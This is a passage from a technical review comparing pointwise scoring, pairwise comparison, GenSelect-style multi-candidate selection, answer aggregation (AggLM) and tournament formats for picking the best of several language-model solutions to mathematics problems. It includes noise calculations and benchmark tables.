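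The extra step also used much more computation. Three finalists form three pairs, so it added 300 comparisons to the checks they had already received. With 50 checks and a true pass rate of 90%, a score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a 5-point gap between two finalists could easily be due to chance. Another 300 separate checks might also have resolved some of these ties, but Zhao and colleagues didn't report that test. Each figure in the table also comes from a single run.

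The same paper contains a more direct test, although the paper doesn't use it this way. The test uses difficult problems from the paper's experiments, each with one correct and one wrong response. Models either judged a single response or saw both and had to pick the correct one. To turn separate judgments into a choice, we can pick the response the model accepts if it rejects the other, and pick at random otherwise. The expected accuracy of this method is the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected.

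| Model | Correct accepted (%) | Wrong rejected (%) | Choice from separate verdicts (%) | Choice by comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5 | 31.0 | 53.8 | 43.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6 | 22.5 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5 | 44.5 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4 | 56.5 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

Comparison made almost no difference for three of the five models. GPT-4o did worse than chance when comparing, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking clearly benefited. This happened even though the comparison prompt suggested looking for disagreements and guaranteed that at least one response was correct.

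Taking a majority over five attempts made comparison look better. Its lead over scoring was 23 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 for o1-preview, but the accuracy of GPT-4o's comparisons fell to 35.4%. Taking a majority over repeated comparisons makes the result worse if the model tends to prefer the wrong response.

These models are old, and Zhao and colleagues chose responses that had caused trouble in their own experiments. Still, the results suggest that a second solution helps only if the judge can work out which one is right where the two disagree. A model that can't do the disputed step correctly may choose the more persuasive version.

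### How much noise a comparison can have

Suppose a judge's score for a solution equals its quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. To choose between two solutions, the judge scores each and takes the higher. Both errors affect the result, so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. If the better solution leads by a quality gap Δ, then

P(scoring picks the better one) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

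P(comparison picks the better one) = Φ(Δ / τ).

Comparison is therefore more accurate when τ is less than σ√2. For solutions that are either right or wrong, Δ measures how much more convincing the correct one looks to the judge.

If Δ = 1 and σ = 1, scoring each solution once picks the better one Φ(0.71) = 76% of the time, while a comparison with τ = 1 picks it Φ(1) = 84% of the time. If the judge instead scores each solution twice and averages, the standard deviation of the error in each average is 1/√2, that of the difference is 1, and the accuracy rises to 84%. One comparison is therefore as accurate as four separate scores. The comparison needs a longer prompt because it contains both solutions, but the judge still reads twice as much when it produces four scores.

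The result depends on comparisons being less noisy than two scores taken together, and nothing guarantees this. A judge who silently scores both solutions and subtracts one score from the other has τ = σ√2 and gains nothing. The benefit comes from errors that affect both solutions equally. If r is the correlation between the two errors within one comparison, then

τ² = 2σ²(1 − r).

The example with τ = 1 corresponds to r = 0.5. A judge who misreads the problem or applies an unusually strict standard may misjudge both solutions in the same direction, and this shared error cancels when the judge compares them. Comparisons can also introduce errors, such as a preference for the solution in a particular position, and these raise τ.

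Averaging has a limit too. The calculation assumes that every check is independent, but a model may overlook the same flaw each time it reads a solution. Suppose half of the variance in a score comes from errors that recur in every check of that solution. Two checks of each solution then raise the accuracy from 76% to 79%, rather than the 84% that independent checks would give, and no number of checks can raise it above 84%. Comparison could be most valuable here, because a competing solution without the flaw might help the judge locate an error that it misses on every reading.

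### What human judges do

Shah and colleagues measured the two kinds of noise in people. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could compare σ√2 with τ.

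| Task | Errors when comparing (%) | Errors from separate numbers (%) | Median time comparing (s) | Median time giving numbers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 | 17 | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 | 84 | 305 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 | 66 | 134 |
| Relevance of search results | 22 | 27 | 105 | 185 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29 | 31 | 251 | 342 |
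| Number of spelling mistakes | 40 | 46 | 144 | 525 |

(For search results and taglines, which have no correct answer, the figures show how often participants disagreed with one another.)

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks. Differences in leniency between people can't explain this, because each pair of scores converted into a comparison came from the same person. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by first giving each item a number. But the advantage varied a great deal between tasks. In counting spelling mistakes, the task most like checking a solution for errors, both methods had error rates close to the 50% expected from guessing.

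The researchers also combined answers from five people at a time to estimate the actual values in three of the tasks. For spelling mistakes, estimates from numerical answers had a slightly smaller squared error (0.350 against 0.358), but comparisons ranked the items more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.277 against 0.129. Comparisons also gave better rankings for city distances and piano notes. Ranking matters more for Best-of-N, which never uses the values themselves.

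Their theory explains why neither method is always better. With n judgements spread evenly over d items, the lowest squared error that scoring can guarantee is dσ²/n per item. For comparing, the lowest guaranteed error lies between two multiples of dτ²/n. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so the choice depends on the noise levels and not on the number of items or judgements. But the two multiples are at best about 0.0002 and 80, too far apart to show how low the noise in comparisons must be for comparing to be better. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), also states its conditions in terms of the two noise levels and the range of qualities. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise on a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

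Teachers and examiners have tried comparison on a larger scale, under the name comparative judgement. Examiners see pairs of students' scripts and pick the better one, and a model such as Bradley-Terry converts their choices into scores. *Assessing mathematical problem solving using comparative judgement* (Jones, Swan and Pollitt, 2015) tested this with 23 mathematics education specialists in two groups. Each group compared 18 scripts from GCSE mathematics, the national exam students in England take at about 16. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.87, and the combined ranking correlated at 0.91 with the official grades. On 18 scripts with longer, less structured problems, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.88.

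The specialists reached this level of agreement even though some GCSE scripts ran to 47 pages and several judges complained that their decisions felt arbitrary. The study doesn't show that comparing was better than marking, because the researchers had no second set of marks to measure how consistent ordinary marking was. They expected marking to be more consistent on the GCSE papers, which consist mostly of short questions with definite answers. Competition problems with a single numerical answer are similar. Jones and colleagues also suspected that some experienced examiners graded the scripts in their heads and then compared the grades.

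A study of pupils assessing one another's work was more favourable to comparison. Jones (2024), who conducted the study with Chris Wheadon, reports in *Validity objections to comparative judgement* that the pupils' absolute judgements had an average reliability of −0.02 and their comparative judgements 0.86. The absolute judgements were therefore too unreliable to use, while the comparisons produced a stable ranking. Jones acknowledges that most research on comparative judgement comes from its advocates, himself included.

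Researchers still disagree about why comparative judgement works. According to *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* (2022), supporters credit putting two scripts side by side, since people judge relative quality better than absolute quality. Benton and Gallacher tested this with artificial comparisons. They took the pairs from a real comparison study, looked up the marks that a single examiner had given both essays in each pair, and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then analysed these results as if examiners had compared the essays.

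The artificial comparisons worked as well as the real ones. They had a correlation of 0.56 with coursework, against 0.57 for the real comparisons, and 0.65 with English literature results, against 0.61. Placing the essays side by side apparently added nothing. The benefit came from combining about 13 judgements per essay and from removing differences in leniency.

This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that individual comparisons are more accurate, but the judges were very different. Experienced examiners with a detailed mark scheme have a fairly stable scale, while most people have no reliable sense of the distance between two cities. A language model that checks a solution against a definite answer may be more like the examiners, at least if it can follow the mathematics.

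*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) compared the time the two approaches take. Examiners spent about three minutes giving each English essay a quick mark out of ten. The average of three such marks had a correlation of 0.71 with results on a similar essay question. Comparative judgement needed about ten comparisons per essay to reach the same correlation. For 1,000 essays, the comparisons would take 304 hours and the quick marks 157. The two methods used different samples of essays, and the differences in predictive value between them weren't statistically significant. The study nevertheless supports the noise calculation's result that several quick, independent scores can match comparisons.

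### What the arguments predict

If comparison does better mainly because single scores are noisy or tied, its lead should be largest when the pointwise judge gives each candidate one rating on a coarse scale, and should shrink as the judge averages more checks. A fair experiment therefore has to report how many times the model judged each candidate and how much text it read and wrote.

If comparison helps a judge find mistakes, it should keep some of its lead over scoring even when each score is an average of many separate checks. The lead should be larger for models that can resolve a disputed step and for solutions detailed enough to show where they differ. It should be smaller when the wrong candidates share a mistake. In the example with eight candidates, comparing two of the four solutions that end in 97 reveals nothing, so the judge needs to see one of them beside a solution that ends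 in 113. Reading more candidates at once makes that more likely, but it also gives the model more text to keep track of.

If the calibration argument is right, comparing should help most on work without a fixed standard, and correcting a judge's overall leniency should help little on a single competition problem. Proofs should be harder to compare than short answers, because all the candidates claim to prove the same statement and so have no conflicting final answers to show that one of them contains an error.

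Comparison picks a winner even when every candidate is wrong, whereas a pointwise judge can reject them all. Rejecting them all is useful if the developer can draw more samples or leave the problem unanswered. Accuracy at choosing from a fixed set of candidates doesn't measure this advantage.

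## Choosing among several solutions in one prompt: how GenSelect works

GenSelect puts up to 16 candidates in one prompt, so the judge is more likely to see conflicting answers side by side. The judge writes out a comparison before naming the best candidate.

### From four candidates to one index

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6, and a model has written four candidate solutions. All four add the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6, then subtract the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6, because the sum counts them twice. Candidates 0, 1 and 3 mistakenly subtract only the 4 multiples of 24 and get 37. Candidate 2 correctly subtracts the 8 multiples of 12 and gets 33. A majority vote therefore returns the wrong answer, 37.

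A GenSelect prompt contains the problem, followed by a summary of each candidate, numbered from 0. The instructions in the original prompt by Toshniwal and colleagues then set out three stages.

In the first stage, screening, the model groups the solutions by final answer, explains any contradictions between the groups, and eliminates solutions with clear errors. Here three solutions give 37 and one gives 33. The groups differ on whether a number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by 24. The number 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24, so the three solutions that give 37 are wrong.

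In the second stage, the model checks the remaining solutions for accuracy, logical order, completeness and the handling of special cases. If a solution contains a mistake that is corrected later, the model also assesses the correction. In the third stage, it compares the solutions still viable on efficiency, clarity, sophistication and robustness. In the example, only candidate 2 is left, so the model ends its reply with "Judgment: [2]", and the system returns 33.

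The model works through all three stages in one continuous reply, but nothing forces it to follow them. It could instead solve the problem itself and pick whichever candidate agrees with its answer. That works well if the model can solve the problem, but then the comparison adds little.

Grouping the solutions also gives the selector a count of how many candidates support each answer, which a pointwise judge doesn't have. The count is useful when the selector can't find the error, because the most common answer is often right. But a selector that relies on it will repeat some of majority voting's mistakes. The third stage favors sophisticated solutions, which aren't necessarily correct. This does no harm when the remaining solutions all have the same answer, but if their answers differ, the selector might choose between them on style.

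In their 2026 follow-up, Toshniwal and colleagues used a much shorter prompt without the three stages. They asked the model to analyse the solutions systematically, identify the best approach and give its index.

### Why the selector reads summaries

Reasoning models' full solutions are too long for many to fit in one prompt. In the AIMO-2 report, solutions from one of NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter models averaged about 11,200 tokens. Sixteen of these would take up about 180,000 tokens, but QwQ-32B has room for only 40,960, including its own reply. Moshkov and colleagues limited summaries to 2,048 tokens each, so 16 of them use at most 32,768. That leaves at least 8,000 tokens for the problem, the instructions and the comparison.

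Toshniwal and colleagues found no significant benefit from complete reasoning traces in their initial experiments, so they used summaries for every method they tested. Only about three traces of average length would fit in a QwQ-32B prompt, so a test with this model couldn't show whether full traces help when comparing more solutions.

A reasoning model ends its output with a short write-up after the long thinking part. Moshkov and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1's write-ups were sometimes very brief and in extreme cases gave only the final answer. A selector given only final answers has no reasoning to compare, so they had another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, write four new summaries of each solution. They removed summaries whose final answer differed from the original solution's and kept the longest of the rest. At most 5% of solutions had no valid summary. For solutions by QwQ-32B,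 Toshniwal and colleagues found that new summaries brought modest benefits over the model's own write-ups.

A summary is useful to the selector only if it preserves the candidate's mistakes. In the divisibility example, a summary saying that the solution "subtracts the numbers counted twice and gets 37" would leave out the false claim about 24. The model writing the summary might also fix a faulty step without mentioning it. Comparing the summary's final answer with the original solution's would catch neither problem.

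### Repeating the choice in a different order

A selector's choice can change from run to run, as can the verdict of a written check. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore repeated the whole selection up to 32 times for their final results, shuffling the candidates each time, and took a majority vote over the chosen answers. Shuffling prevents a bias toward one position, such as first in the list, from favouring the same candidate in every run.

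The vote has to count answers because shuffling changes the candidates' indices, so candidate 2 in one run might be candidate 0 in the next. Counting answers also combines the support for different candidates that reach the same result. If five runs on the divisibility problem choose 33, 33, 37, 33 and 37, the final answer is 33.

Repeating the selection and taking a majority vote helps when the selector is right more often than not. With two rival answers and five independent runs, the majority is right 84% of the time if each run has a 70% chance of choosing the right answer, but 32% of the time if each run has a 40% chance. On Comp-Math-24-25, voting over eight runs was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than a single run.

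When there are too many candidates for one prompt, the selector can compare them in a knockout tournament. Moshkov and colleagues evaluated their trained models differently. They drew 16 of the 64 candidates at random, had the selector choose one, repeated this 64 times, and took a majority vote over the chosen answers.

Random draws put rare correct answers at a disadvantage. If only one of the 64 candidates is correct, it appears in a quarter of the draws on average. Even if the selector recognised it every time, the correct answer would probably lose the vote if the other draws agreed on a wrong one. With three correct candidates, at least one appears in 58% of the draws. A tournament includes every candidate, so even a single correct one can win.

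### Training on another model's choices

Moshkov and colleagues found that prompting reasoning models to compare summaries gave modest gains over majority voting. They then trained models for the task, using problems from OpenMathReasoning, their collection of 540,000 problems from an online mathematics forum. For each problem, they created eight different groups of 2 to 16 randomly drawn solution summaries. Each group included at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

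QwQ-32B then chose a solution from each group, which produced one million selections. The team removed the selections of incorrect solutions and kept about 566,000, so QwQ-32B was right in somewhat more than half of the groups. Groups with more correct solutions are easier, so this rate isn't a good measure of its skill.

Filtering by the result keeps some lucky guesses, as it does with the written checks used to train GenRM-CoT. If one solution is correct, a random guess picks it half the time in a group of two but only about 6% of the time in a group of 16. The examples that pass the filter will therefore tend to come from groups where a correct choice was easy to make.

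The labels are also weak for about 350,000 of the problems, where the team had no answer from the forum. Either they couldn't find one, or a model had converted a proof question into one with a short answer. For these problems, they treated the most common answer among all the generated solutions as correct. If they used the same labels for GenSelect, as seems likely, they partly trained the selector to reproduce a majority vote, including its errors.

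QwQ-32B's comparisons could also be as long as the original solutions, so one selection could take as much computation as another attempt at the problem. The team had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct condense the comparisons and trained their models to write the condensed versions directly. In early experiments, this lowered accuracy by only 1–2% compared with training on the full reasoning. With replies limited to 2,048 tokens, most of the computation goes into reading the prompt, which is relatively fast because a model processes prompt tokens in parallel but writes its reply one token at a time.

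Selection examples made up about a tenth of the 5.5 million training examples. The rest were solutions, some using Python code. The resulting models can solve a problem or choose among solutions, depending on the prompt.

After this training, a small selector did nearly as well as a large one. Voting over code-assisted solutions from the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 119 of the 196 HMMT problems in Comp-Math-24-25. Using the same model as the selector raised the total to 122, and using the 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 123.

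### Training with rewards

Selectors, like pointwise verifiers, can be trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In the 2026 follow-up, Toshniwal and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model.

They chose 37,000 problems from OpenMathReasoning that Qwen3-1.7B solved in fewer than half of its attempts, and for each problem built up to four groups of 2 to 16 candidates. Every group had at least one correct candidate, so that the selector could earn the reward. At most half of each group was correct, so a random choice would earn the reward no more than half the time. They discarded prompts longer than about 16,000 tokens.

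Majority voting can still succeed on groups that pass these filters. If a group has four correct candidates and four wrong ones whose answers all differ, voting picks the correct answer. A selector could therefore earn many of its rewards by choosing the most common answer.

The selector receives a reward if the candidate it names is correct. The training algorithm, called DAPO, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The team used 16 replies per prompt for mathematics. If reply i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

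Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a reply gets a reward of 1 if its choice is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and 4 of the 16 replies are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct reply has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 replies are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

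The table shows the results when different selectors chose among eight solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B. Each selector's figure is an average over eight runs.

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 |
| 1.7B selector, prompted only | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 |
| 4B selector, prompted only | 61.3 | 53.8 | 34.2 |
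| 8B selector, prompted only | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| 1.7B selector, trained | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 |
| Perfect choice | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

Training raised the small selector's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 48.8% to 65.0%, close to that of a prompted model almost five times its size. But the untrained selector was only slightly better than picking a candidate at random. Majority voting, which needs no selector, reached 63.3%, so the trained selector led by half a problem out of 30, and its accuracy varied by about four points between runs. On HMMT 2025, where voting gained nothing over a single sample, the trained selector beat it by 11 points, or more than three problems.

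Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that the untrained 1.7B model did so poorly because it is too specialised in writing solutions to follow the selection instructions. If so, part of the improvement after training may come from learning what the task is and the rest from learning to judge solutions better, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much comes from each.

The trained selector also worked on candidates from stronger models. With solutions from either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, it beat majority voting by 0.7 to 2.0 points on the two AIME tests and by 5 to 6 points on HMMT. On Qwen3-8B's HMMT solutions, it reached 56.3%, while perfect selection would have scored 56.7%. So a selector can be much smaller than the model that wrote the solutions.

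Training on programming problems was less successful. The team labelled candidate programs by running them against tests, which are less reliable than known numerical answers because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Training raised the selector's accuracy on a programming benchmark from 34.7% to 36.8%. The selector trained on mathematics scored almost as high, at 36.5%, and a prompted 8-billion-parameter selector reached 41.2%.

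### Writing a new answer instead of choosing one

A selector can't return a correct answer if every candidate is wrong. A model can instead read the candidates and write a new solution that corrects or combines them. NVIDIA's software supports both methods, and its documentation page *Parallel Thinking* calls the second one GenSynthesis.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model called AggLM for this purpose. (The lead author, Wenting Zhao, isn't the Zhao behind the Gemini experiments described earlier.) Its prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and an instruction to use them as starting points for a correct solution.

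In one AggLM example, the problem is to find the area of a region in the form a√b and then give a + b. All eight candidates were wrong, with answers including 15, 28 and 508. AggLM worked out the area as 507√3 and gave the correct answer, 510, though it wasn't confident and considered switching to 508 because none of the candidates matched its own answer. AggLM can therefore exceed pass@N, which is an upper limit for methods that only select a candidate.

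AggLM also started from Qwen3-1.7B and was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The team divided the training sets of eight candidates into hard ones, where the most common answer was wrong, and easy ones, where it was right. Accuracy on AIME 2024 depended on the mix. Training only on hard sets gave 64.2%, hardly better than the untrained model's 63.6%. Adding half as many easy sets as hard ones gave 70.7%, while including all the easy sets gave 66.2%. The team thinks that hard sets alone produce too few rewards, and that too many easy sets give the model too little practice at finding a correct answer in the minority.

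The next table uses eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B, as the earlier one did, but averages the results over 16 different sets of eight.

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted to write a new answer | 63.6 | 44.9 | 27.9 |
| AggLM, trained to write a new answer | 70.7 | 50.0 | 32.1 |
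| Perfect choice | 76.5 | 61.4 | 44.3 |

AggLM beat voting by 3 to 5 points on these tests. Its lead was largest when few candidates agreed on an answer, and it only matched voting when most of them agreed. Training the model just to solve the same problems didn't produce this gain, and it slightly lowered single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024, to 49.8%.

The untrained model's results support the suspicion that it tends to solve the problem when it should be selecting. On AIME 2024, prompting it to write a new answer, which it can legitimately do by solving the problem again, raised accuracy by 13 points over a single sample. Prompting it to select raised accuracy by only 3 points.

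The two tables don't show whether a trained selector is better than AggLM, because they use different candidates. In the selection study, the scores for a perfect choice all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that the team used only one set of eight candidates per problem. The scores could therefore depend considerably on which candidates were sampled. Voting on AIME 2024 scored 63.3% in that study and 67.9% in the AggLM study, a larger difference than the trained selector's lead over voting. On HMMT 2025, a perfect choice scored 53.3% in the selection study and 44.3% in the AggLM study, so the selector may have had unusually good candidates when it gained its 11 points. Differences in how the two teams sampled solutions may also have contributed. The two methods performed similarly relative to the gap between voting and a perfect choice in each study. The selector closed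 between 22% and 40% of the gap on the three tests, and AggLM closed between 27% and 32%.

In practice the two methods also overlap. Toshniwal and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that merged answers are often copies of one of the inputs. In another published AggLM example, only one of the eight candidates was correct, and the model adopted that candidate's answer, 610.

Training a model to select an answer is easier than training it to write a new one, because developers can check each candidate once, before training begins, and then use it in several groups. During training, the software only has to look up whether the chosen candidate is correct. A batch of 128 prompts with 16 replies to each requires 2,048 lookups. If the model writes new answers instead, the software has to check 2,048 new solutions. Each check takes little compute when it only compares a number with the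 known answer, as in AggLM's training. It takes much more when the software has to run a program against tests or have another model grade a proof.

Merging can also continue for several rounds, with each round's new solutions serving as candidates for the next, as in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning would then require checking the new solutions in every round whose outputs earn a reward.

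NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad chose its final proofs by scoring each one separately, although two of its developers, Ivan Moshkov and Igor Gitman, had also worked on GenSelect. The search left at most three proofs per problem. Moshkov and colleagues report that three versions of the model each graded every proof 16 times on a scale from 0 to 7, and the team submitted the proof with the highest average.

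## Tournaments: reaching one winner from many comparisons

A prompt for QwQ-32B fits about 16 solution summaries, and a pairwise judge reads only two. Choosing among 64 candidates therefore takes several comparisons, and a tournament format sets which candidates to compare and how the results lead to one winner. The number of comparisons determines the total computation, but the running time depends on the number of rounds, because comparisons within a round can run in parallel and each round needs the results of the previous one.

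### Knockout, all-pairs and Swiss formats

A knockout divides the candidates into random groups, and the selector picks one winner from each. This repeats with the winners until only one candidate is left. Each comparison of g candidates removes g − 1 of them, so N candidates need (N − 1)/(g − 1) comparisons, rounded up. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) adopted the pairwise version for Best-of-N because judging every pair takes far more work.

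A pairwise knockout is also easy to extend. Comparing the winners of two four-candidate tournaments amounts to running one tournament with eight candidates. A developer can keep adding candidates this way until time runs out.

In an all-pairs tournament, the selector compares every candidate with every other and chooses the one with the most wins. This takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, but they can all run in parallel. In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested a "league" that needs fewer comparisons because each candidate meets only K random opponents. With 16 candidates, accuracy stopped improving at about four or five opponents each.

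In a Swiss tournament, which is common in chess, no candidate is eliminated. After each round, the software ranks the candidates by their results and pairs those with similar scores that haven't been compared yet. With N candidates, R rounds take RN/2 comparisons. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the Swiss format is the most efficient of the standard formats.

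The table shows the costs for 64 candidates.

| Format | Comparisons | Rounds | Summaries read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, groups of 2 | 63 | 6 | 126 |
| Knockout, groups of 4 | 21 | 3 | 84 |
| Knockout, groups of 8 | 9 | 2 | 72 |
| Knockout, groups of 16 | 5 | 2 | 68 |
| Swiss, six rounds | 192 | 6 | 384 |
| League, five random opponents each | 320 | 1 | 640 |
| All pairs | 2,016 | 1 | 4,032 |

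With groups of 16, the second round has only four candidates. Moving from pairs to groups of 16 roughly halves the text the selector reads and cuts the number of replies from 63 to 5. Saving replies matters more with a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before each choice. Toshniwal and colleagues recommend large groups for this reason, and found that group size hardly affected accuracy.

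A knockout finds a winner but doesn't rank the other candidates reliably, since half of them are compared only once. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) turned the format into a grading method by averaging all the scores an answer received in its matches. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the correlation with expert scores rose from 0.615 to 0.648 for answers to university exam questions but fell from 0.397 to 0.268 for translations.

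### How errors accumulate

Suppose only one of 64 candidates is correct, and it wins each pairing with probability 0.9. It has to win six pairings in a row, which happens 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. With groups of eight it has to win only two rounds, but each round is harder because the selector must pick it from eight candidates instead of two. Groups of eight are safer than pairs here only if the selector picks the correct candidate from its group more than about 73% of the time, since 0.73² is also about 53%.

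Developers can reduce the risk by repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote. Three comparisons per pairing raise the chance of winning it from 90% to 97.2%, and the chance of surviving six rounds from 53% to 84%. This triples the number of comparisons to 189. Repeating only the late rounds takes fewer comparisons. The last three rounds have seven pairings, so judging each five times adds 28 comparisons and raises the chance of survival to 71%.

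These figures assume independent errors, and repeating a comparison doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) therefore has several verifiers compare the same two solutions, each on a different aspect such as logical soundness. The candidate with more votes advances. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than general comparisons with the same compute budget. Each verifier also judges the pair in both orders, which doubles the number of model calls. With five verifiers, a knockout among eight candidates takes 70 calls.

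### Why several correct candidates help

Guan and Du report that, in practice, strong candidates rarely dropped out early. One likely reason is that many problems have more than one correct candidate. If two of the 64 candidates are correct, and each still has a 0.9 chance of beating a wrong one, the chance that a correct candidate wins the tournament is 75%, up from 53% with only one correct candidate.

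Chen and colleagues derive how the share of correct candidates changes from round to round. If a share p is correct and a correct candidate beats a wrong one with probability q, the expected share in the next round is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

The first term covers pairs in which both candidates are correct, so the winner is correct whatever the judge decides. The second term covers mixed pairs. If a quarter of the candidates are correct and q = 0.9, their share grows to 40%, 59%, 79%, 92%, 98% and 99.5% over six rounds. With a weaker judge, q = 0.6, it reaches only 52% after six rounds. If q is below one half, the share shrinks in every round, so a larger tournament gives a worse result.

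The same paper proves a limit on how often a pairwise knockout fails. Let p_gen be the chance that a single sample is correct, and p_comp the lowest chance that one comparison favours the correct solution, over all pairs of a correct and a wrong one. If the judge compares each pair K times and takes a majority vote, then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²),

where ⌈log₂ N⌉ is the number of rounds. The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second comes from following one correct candidate through the tournament. The exponential limits the chance of a wrong majority in any one of its pairings, and there is at most one pairing per round.

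With p_gen = 0.25, p_comp = 0.9 and 64 candidates, the first term is negligible, and K = 20 brings the limit on the failure rate down to about 1%. With K = 1 the limit is above 4, which guarantees nothing because a failure rate can't exceed 1, yet the round-by-round calculation gives a failure rate of only 0.5%. The limit is so loose because the formula relies on a single correct candidate surviving. A second theorem uses the round-by-round calculation to show that the failure rate also approaches zero when K stays fixed and only N grows.

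Both theorems require comparisons to be better than chance for every pair of a correct and a wrong solution, so one unusually persuasive wrong solution is enough to break the condition. Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With a mix of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 45% with one sample to 55% with a knockout among 64. They then reran the tournaments on only the problems where comparisons had looked better than chance, and accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off.

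For the mixed models, a knockout among eight candidates was more accurate than majority voting over 64. With four comparisons per pairing, the knockout took 36 model calls, including those used to generate the candidates, while voting took 64. With Llama 3.1 alone, the knockout was not consistently more accurate than voting.

### Two knockout designs from 2025

In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge knockout matches between solutions to mathematics problems. The judge reads two solutions, checks them in writing, and labels each one correct or incorrect. If both pass, the software advances one at random. If both fail, both drop out, so a tournament can end without a winner.

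The design also groups candidates into teams by final answer. The judge compares only members of different teams, and the tournament stops once all the remaining candidates share an answer. In the earlier example with eight candidates, suppose the draw pairs the four solutions ending in 97 with the other four. If the judge labels every solution correctly, only the two solutions ending in 113 remain after four comparisons, so the tournament ends. An ordinary knockout would take seven comparisons in three rounds.

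To create training data, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 2.2 million pairs in 343,000 practice tournaments. It labelled both solutions correctly in 1.3 million of these pairs, or about 59%. The team kept 432,000 of these judgements after removing those that didn't follow the instructions closely.

The trained judge beat majority voting in 16 of 18 tests on two benchmarks. With 64 candidates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy was 65.6% on MATH-500, compared with 58.8% for voting, and 25.5% on the harder Olympiad Bench, compared with 23.3%. We can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from the tournament and how much from the judge's training and written checks. Another model in the study also read solutions in pairs but scored them without reasoning first. Its average on MATH-500 was the lowest of the eight reward models used for comparison, so reading solutions in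 pairs wasn't enough on its own to produce good results.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a pairwise judge trained by reinforcement learning, which earns +1 for picking the right response and −1 for picking the wrong one. The judge has to choose even if both responses are wrong. On pairs of answers to MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 88.0% of the time. In knockout tournaments among 32 candidates from the same benchmark, it ended with a correct answer 82.0% of the time. At 88% accuracy per comparison, a lone correct candidate would survive five rounds only 53% of the time, so many of the problems probably had several correct candidates.

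Taking the majority of five judgements per pairing raised accuracy on single pairs by 2.5 points, to 90.5%, and accuracy of the knockouts by 4.1 points, to 86.1%. We would expect a larger gain in the knockouts if errors accumulate over rounds.

The paper also compares the knockout with an all-pairs tournament, using eight candidates per MATH problem. The all-pairs version converts wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. It took 28 comparisons instead of 7 and was 0.3 points more accurate with both the smaller judge (88.5% against 88.2%) and the larger one (90.3% against 90.0%). With eight votes per pairing, the difference fell to 0.1 points. Using the larger judge raised accuracy by 1.7 to 1.8 points, so the judge's size mattered more than the tournament format.

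### When judgements form a cycle

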